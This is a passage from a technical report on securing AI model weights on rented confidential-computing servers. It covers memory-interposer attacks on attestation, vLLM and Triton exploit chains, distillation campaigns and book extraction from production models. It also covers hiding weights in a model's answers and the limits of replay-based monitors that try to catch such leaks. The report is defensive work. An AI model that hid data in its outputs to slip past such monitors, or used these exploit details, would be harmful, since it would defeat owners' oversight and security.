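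Some practitioners think confidential computing should have a more modest aim. The Ritual engineer's survey quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who considers it a mistake to try to eliminate trust in the host altogether. In Glaze's view, the technology is useful because it makes it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data, and a provider that stole from customers would destroy its business if a whistleblower revealed the theft. This reasoning is reassuring about a large cloud company with many customers, but less so about a provider that competes with the model owner or one whose government can give it secret orders.

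### What each remedy can stop

Most available remedies restrict which machines can receive the key or who has physical access to those machines. They differ mainly in which attackers they stop.

| Remedy | Outsider with a server elsewhere | Dishonest technician | Dishonest service provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting only listed machines | Stops the attack | Fails if the technician can open a listed machine | Fails for the same reason |
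| Proof that a machine belongs to the provider | Stops the attack | Fails | Fails |
| The provider's guards and cameras | No effect | Make the attack harder | Fail |
| Seals and cameras controlled by the model owner | No effect | Can reveal the attack | Can reveal the attack |
| Memory encryption with freshness and no repeated ciphertext | Stops these attacks | Stops these attacks | Stops these attacks |

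### Accepting only known machines

The easiest improvement is to have the key service accept only listed machines. Each Intel attestation identifies the machine that produced it, and an AMD report identifies the chip. An attacker who steals a key from a spare server can sign false measurements with it, but the certificate still identifies the spare server. The owner in the example rents one server, so the key service can reject every other machine. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects were adopting such lists after TEE.fail. Phala says it now ties each server in its cloud to a hardware identifier and lets users check the list.

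If the provider fits an interposer before the owner registers the server, the owner's list of approved servers will include a compromised machine. The owner should therefore inspect the memory slots before adding the server, or pay someone independent to do it.

A company with thousands of servers can't inspect each one, and a hospital doesn't know which servers its supplier uses, so both need someone to vouch for the machines. Intel proposes Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the provider signs a statement that it owns the machine with a particular identifier. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) requires every statement to have an expiry date, because the format has no built-in way to revoke one. It recommends short validity periods, but Intel's software defaults to five years.

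Google offers a simpler service that lets a customer look up a TDX machine's identifier in a public registry to check whether the machine belongs to Google. Flashbots has added this check, which works only for Google's machines, to its verification software. Microsoft's Azure signs a certificate that serves a similar purpose. The survey found no equivalent of Intel's endorsements for AMD's SEV-SNP.

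Ownership records can go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) warn that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine from its data centre and attack it elsewhere. The machine would still pass verification until the endorsement expired or the provider corrected its records.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, designed a stricter check that also examines the host. It uses the server's trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records which software has started and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies the TPM. The confidential VM's report includes a hash of the TPM's signing key, and its measurements overlap with the TPM's, so the verifier can tell when an attacker has combined a VM on one machine with a TPM on another. They built a prototype for TDX on Google Cloud. SEV-SNP lacks some of the measurements the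 check needs.

These proofs cannot protect the model from the provider. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the provider won't tamper with its own hardware because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. The proofs are more useful to the hospital, which can confirm that the model runs in a reputable company's data centre and not on a server in someone's home.

### Guards, seals and cages

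Large cloud companies guard their data centres well. The survey describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's sites. An interposer attack there would take several people, any of whom might leave evidence or talk. Smaller providers may have much weaker security, so the owner should ask who can enter the server room, whether anyone is allowed to work there alone, and how long the provider keeps camera recordings.

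To guard against the provider, the owner needs physical controls of its own. It could rent a locked cage, put numbered seals on the server and install a camera that sends pictures to its own office. An attacker normally has to switch a server off to insert anything between a memory module and its slot, so the owner can treat every unexplained shutdown as possible tampering and withhold the data key until someone has checked the seals. A skilled intruder may be able to open and replace the seals, but they make it much harder to tamper with the server quickly and unnoticed.

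Soldering the memory to the motherboard would remove the slot that current interposers use. A more skilled attacker could still tap the wires, and an attestation can't prove that the memory is soldered. A sealed enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it, like a hardware security module, would be stronger, but it would be hard to build around a server with eight GPUs, which needs a lot of cooling and regular repairs. RAND requires this kind of physical protection for a TEE at SL4.

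Chip companies make tamper-resistant products, but not for this purpose. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon in its Versal family of programmable chips, which are not server processors.

### What freshness would cost

The lasting remedy is better memory encryption. If the processor added a counter *n* to the calculation and increased it with every write, the same value would encrypt differently each time:

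*C* = *E*(*K*, *A*, *n*, *P*)

The processor would also store an authentication tag with each block, so that old data would fail the check. Server chips leave this out because it would use too much memory. Processors usually handle memory in 64-byte blocks, so 1 TB contains about 15.6 billion blocks. With an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag for each block, the protection would take up about 250 GB, a quarter as much memory as it protects.

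The counters take up far too much space to keep on the processor, so they would have to go in the memory modules, where an attacker could replay them too. The usual solution is a tree in which each group of counters has its own counter, those counters are grouped in the same way, and so on up to a single value that never leaves the processor. With eight counters in each group, 1 TB of memory needs about 12 levels, compared with 8 for the 512 MB that Intel's PC processors protected. The processor may have to check several levels before it can trust the data it reads. Keeping recently used counters in the processor's cache avoids many of these checks, but programs that read from scattered locations in a large memory would still slow down.

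A design with less overhead might protect only the most sensitive data in this way, such as page tables, measurements and keys. That should stop DDRop from forging a report and TEE.fail from stealing an attestation key, though the rest of a VM's memory would remain exposed. Another approach is to put security circuits in the memory. *YAVIN* (2026) proposes that the processor and memory authenticate all traffic between them, but the design is for small devices that compute inside their memory, not for today's servers.

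Software can reduce the leak without new chips. According to reporting quoted in a comment on Schneier's post, TEE.fail suggests storing a changing 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data, so that the ciphertext never repeats. This doubles the memory needed, which is acceptable for a 32-byte key but not for a whole VM. It doesn't stop DDRop, because the old counter stays in place along with the old data. The owner also can't add counters to Intel's enclave, which holds the attestation key.

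Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors, so the weakness will probably last as long as the server does. Unlike the B200, accelerators that receive the key directly, as in the GuardAIn prototype, would avoid the problem by keeping the weights and their key out of the server's memory.

### Why HBM is harder to probe

An attacker who could tap a B200's HBM could read the weights without forging anything, because they are stored there in plaintext. The GPU reads them constantly, and at about 8 TB per second it can read its whole 125 GB share of the example model in about 16 milliseconds, so the attacker would soon see every value.

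The hardest part of probing HBM is reaching its wires. A DDR5 module has 64 data lines, excluding those for error correction. A B200 has 8,192, with 1,024 for each of its eight HBM stacks, and they run through a slice of silicon underneath the chips. The contacts are only tens of micrometres apart. An attacker would have to open the package, attach probes without spoiling the signals, and keep the GPU cool while it used around a kilowatt of power, and a mistake could destroy the GPU.

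No published attack appears to have read the HBM of a working GPU in this way. Specialist chip-analysis laboratories have some of the necessary tools, so a state might succeed where a data-centre technician could not. The price of tapping server memory fell from about $170,000 to under $1,000 in five years, so the difficulty of probing HBM today is weak evidence that it will stay safe for long. For now, a thief has little reason to try, because a $159 board in the memory slot next to the processor can yield the key to the same weights.

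## Ways to lose a model that the hardware does not stop

A TEE protects whatever program the owner has approved, including the mistakes in it. A thief who finds such a mistake, or who gets the model from somewhere outside the TEE, has no need of a forged report or an interposer. NVIDIA states that its confidential VMs do not protect against several losses of this kind. Apart from side channels and physical attacks, it lists four:

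| What NVIDIA excludes | Who is harmed | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious VM image from the model owner | The data owner | Source review or an outside audit, with a reproducible build |
| Flawed serving code inside the VM | Both owners | Less code, quick updates, limits on outgoing traffic |
| An application that logs prompts or answers | The data owner | Agreed logging rules and a review of the code |
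| A corrupt key-release administrator | The model owner | A second person's approval for each policy change |

The hospital in the example should worry most about a malicious image and about logging. Attestation would detect neither, because the VM is running the image that the model owner approved. NVIDIA expects companies to agree on signed builds, permitted network paths and logging rules instead of reading all of each other's source code. It says high-assurance deployments may still need a source review or an outside audit, especially where the code handles customers' data. A service that summarises patients' notes handles almost only such data, so the hospital has good reason to ask for a review or audit.

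An honest model owner can also ship a malicious image if an intruder has broken into the computers that build it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk on Intel's SGX enclaves that showed developers downloading their build tools over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have swapped the tools for versions that add malware. The owner would then compute the reference value from the infected image, so it would pass attestation.

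### A parser next to the weights

The serving program is a large target because it holds the plaintext weights and reads whatever strangers send it, which can include images, videos and links. The libraries that decode these formats are large and complicated. An attacker who takes over the serving program can make the GPU copy the weights back to the VM.

The serving program vLLM had a flaw of this kind, disclosed in February 2026. The security company OX Security puts its downloads at more than three million a month in *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attack has two parts:

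1. The attacker sends an invalid image. vLLM returns the image library's error message, which contains a memory address. Operating systems place programs at unpredictable positions in memory so that attackers can't aim at them, and this address reduces about four billion possible positions to about eight.
2. The attacker exploits a second bug, in the decoder for JPEG 2000 images, to overwrite memory and run commands on the server.

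GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) explains that a malicious video link is enough to deliver the attack, and that a default installation of vLLM doesn't require users to log in. Version 0.14.1 fixes the flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards. Companies that get vLLM as part of another product may have to wait for that product's update. The NVD record did not include Red Hat's fixed build of its own inference server, version 3.3, until 29 June.

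The example server would still pass attestation after such an attack. If the model handles only text, the owner can avoid this flaw by switching off image and video input. Otherwise the owner has to build a new VM image and make the key service refuse the old one, as with outdated firmware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the reuse of an old, flawed image a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

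Other flaws suggest that vLLM's was not an isolated case. In 2025 the security company Wiz found a series of bugs in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an attacker who had not logged in could start from a small information leak and end with full control of the server. SecurityWeek, a news site, quotes a warning that this could lead to the theft of AI models. OSV's public record of one of the bugs, *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), gives 25.07 as the fixed version. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes another serious vLLM flaw, from June 2026, that let an attacker run code on a server by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The risk from this flaw is small for an owner who loads only their own weights but large for a service that loads models chosen by its customers.

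Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container image, adding only the libraries the program needs and auditing those. They also point out that dangerous input can come from the host as well as from users. The VM contains small clients for looking up addresses, making secure connections and contacting the key service, and a hostile host can send malformed replies to any of them.

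The operator could also decode images in a separate confidential VM that never receives the key to the weights, and pass only the pixel values to the serving program. A bug in the decoder might then expose users' pictures, but an attacker would need a second flaw to reach the model.

### Smuggling weights out in the answers

An intruder inside the VM still has to get the weights out. If the intruder is an outsider, a firewall beyond the VM can block every connection except the ones the service needs. The firewall does not stop a dishonest service provider, because the intruder's code only has to put the weights in shared memory, where the host can read them.

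Even a strict firewall has to let the model's answers through, and an intruder can hide data in their wording. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check for this. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks one using pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. A trusted server that knows the seed can replay the prompt and work out which token should have come next. Software that hides data must sometimes pick a different one. Replaying is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer, because the server can process all the finished tokens together.

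For one model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the check leaves a thief less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity to leak data. If a service sends out about 1,000 GB a day, the check raises the time needed to leak a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200. Only a large fleet produces that much text. Eight B200s together writing 10,000 tokens per second would produce about 4 GB a day.

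Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) report in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that a reliable alarm was harder to build than these figures suggest. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper.) Small numerical differences between the two servers changed at least one token in 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers, depending on the model. The researchers began by raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous. Nearly every honest run of 250 answers set off this alarm, but the simpler of their two simulated attacks never did.

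Their replacement adds up weak evidence over many answers. It raised no false alarms in the tests and caught the simpler attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers. But it missed some slower leaks by an attacker who knew the seed, including one of 0.0304 bits per token.

At that rate, leaking the example model's eight trillion bits would take more than 800 years at 10,000 tokens per second. The 256-bit data key, however, would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the length used in the test. A thief who already had the encrypted file could then decrypt it. The serving program should therefore erase the data key as soon as the weights are loaded, so that a later intruder has to take the weights themselves.

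The replay server must hold its own plaintext copy of the weights and read users' prompts, so it should also run in a TEE. The hospital would have to verify the replay server as carefully as it verifies the main server.

### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, the program from Jain and colleagues, shuffles weights in GPU memory to protect them from a thief who gets a raw copy of that memory. Its threat model is almost the reverse of confidential computing's. Jain and colleagues trust the operating system, hypervisor and drivers of the machine that runs the model. The attacker is outside that machine and might use another computer in the data centre, another tenant's GPU on the same links, or a tap on the PCIe connection. They can see raw bytes, but not the tables that show which bytes belong to which part of the model.

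CloakLM breaks up the regular layout that would let a thief manage without those tables. It makes three changes:

- It loads the layers in a random order.
- It scatters the weights across GPU memory in pages of 2 MB, and can reshuffle them while the model runs.
- It fills spare PCIe capacity with dummy traffic, which slows anyone who is copying memory over the same link.

Jain and colleagues then attacked their own system, assuming a thief who knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to test against. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 GB of a model from a memory dump with standard software, but not even 64 MB with CloakLM. The dummy traffic slowed copying 48 GB over PCIe from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

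The program did not measurably slow answers when it reshuffled at most once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. A shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The dummy traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of a model with eight billion parameters and 35.5 seconds to that of one with 30 billion. At that rate, it would add about 20 minutes for the example model, although loading on eight GPUs in parallel might reduce the delay. The owner could probably leave out the dummy traffic in confidential mode, since the link is already encrypted and much slower.

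These results come from a fairly simple attack that tried the pieces in different orders until the model gave the right answer. Each 2 MB page still holds about a million 16-bit weights in their original order, so a better attacker might match pages by their statistical patterns. GPUs also usually keep their page tables in their own memory, so a complete dump could include the map that undoes the shuffling. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read that map. They tested NVIDIA L40S cards, which use GDDR6 memory instead of HBM, and simulated the PCIe tap in software.

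CloakLM's overhead is low enough to make it a reasonable extra defense against someone who obtains part of a GPU's memory. It doesn't help against an intruder inside the VM, because the serving program can always locate its weights.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A customer can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the customer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Encryption can't prevent this, because the customer pays to receive the answers.

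AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) describes distillation on a much larger scale. The three US security agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the companies hid behind proxy services and had teams of developers share premium subscriptions.

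Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. The agencies call it the core of these companies' AI development, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

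Everyone quoted has a stake in the answer. Settling the question would require comparing the same model trained with and without the answers from American models. Distillation seems to give a rival less than stealing the weights would. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

Distillers can easily evade rate limits, the obvious defence, by spreading their requests across many accounts. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the law and national security site Lawfare. That averages about 670 per account, which many honest customers would exceed. The agencies recommend looking for suspicious patterns across accounts, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. They also report that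 the Chinese companies switch automatically to another route when one is blocked and test the answers for signs of tampering. These defences will probably make distillation slower and more expensive without stopping it.

Confidential computing makes distillation harder to detect because the model owner can't search the hospital's prompts for signs of it if they are encrypted so that only the VM can read them. The owner can still count requests and notice a new account that immediately runs at its maximum, which are among the signals the agencies suggest. Altering answers on evidence this weak would be reckless in a medical service, because a doctor wrongly suspected of distillation could get a wrong summary.

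### Training data that comes back in the answers

Models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them to users. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two entire books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 also reproduced book text, without any technique to bypass their safeguards.

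*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and finds that extraction risk is generally higher in the larger ones. It also finds that the models reproduce some passages with a few characters changed, which a search for exact copies would miss. A filter on the example model's answers should therefore look for close matches as well as exact ones.

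Famous books are an extreme case because copies and quotations of them appear all over the internet, and models memorise repeated text more easily. A model is less likely to reproduce a patient's record that appears only once, but hospitals often copy the same notes from one document to the next. Hospitals that train a shared model inside a TEE should remove names and duplicates first, then test whether the finished model completes real records. They could also train with differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of any one record but usually makes the model less accurate. Rate limits would slow down someone searching for records, although a single answer can expose a patient.

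### Copies outside the TEE

The owner stored the example model before encrypting it for the rented server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that weights on the owner's own storage are normally unencrypted at that stage, and that an insecure backup can defeat the whole system. Researchers may keep other copies on the clusters where they test and fine-tune the model. A thief will look for the least protected copy, so money spent on hardening the rented server is partly wasted if everyone in the company can read an old checkpoint.

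The owner should start by listing every copy of the model and who can read it, then delete or encrypt the copies that nobody needs. Most researchers only need to run the model, so they can send their experiments to a protected cluster that returns results and limits how much data it sends out. This is harder for work on the model's internals, because researchers may need large amounts of intermediate data, and someone has to decide case by case what may leave the cluster.

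Some employees will always have legitimate access, and encryption offers little protection against theft by someone whose job requires the key. In 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios.

The most direct remedy is two-person approval, in which a second employee must approve each export of weights, each new VM image and each change to the key-release policy. One bribed employee or one stolen account is then not enough to take the model, provided the system enforces the rule and no administrator can switch it off alone. The second person also has to understand each request. If dozens arrive a day, people will approve them without reading them, so the owner should keep exports of the full weights rare enough for each to be reviewed carefully.
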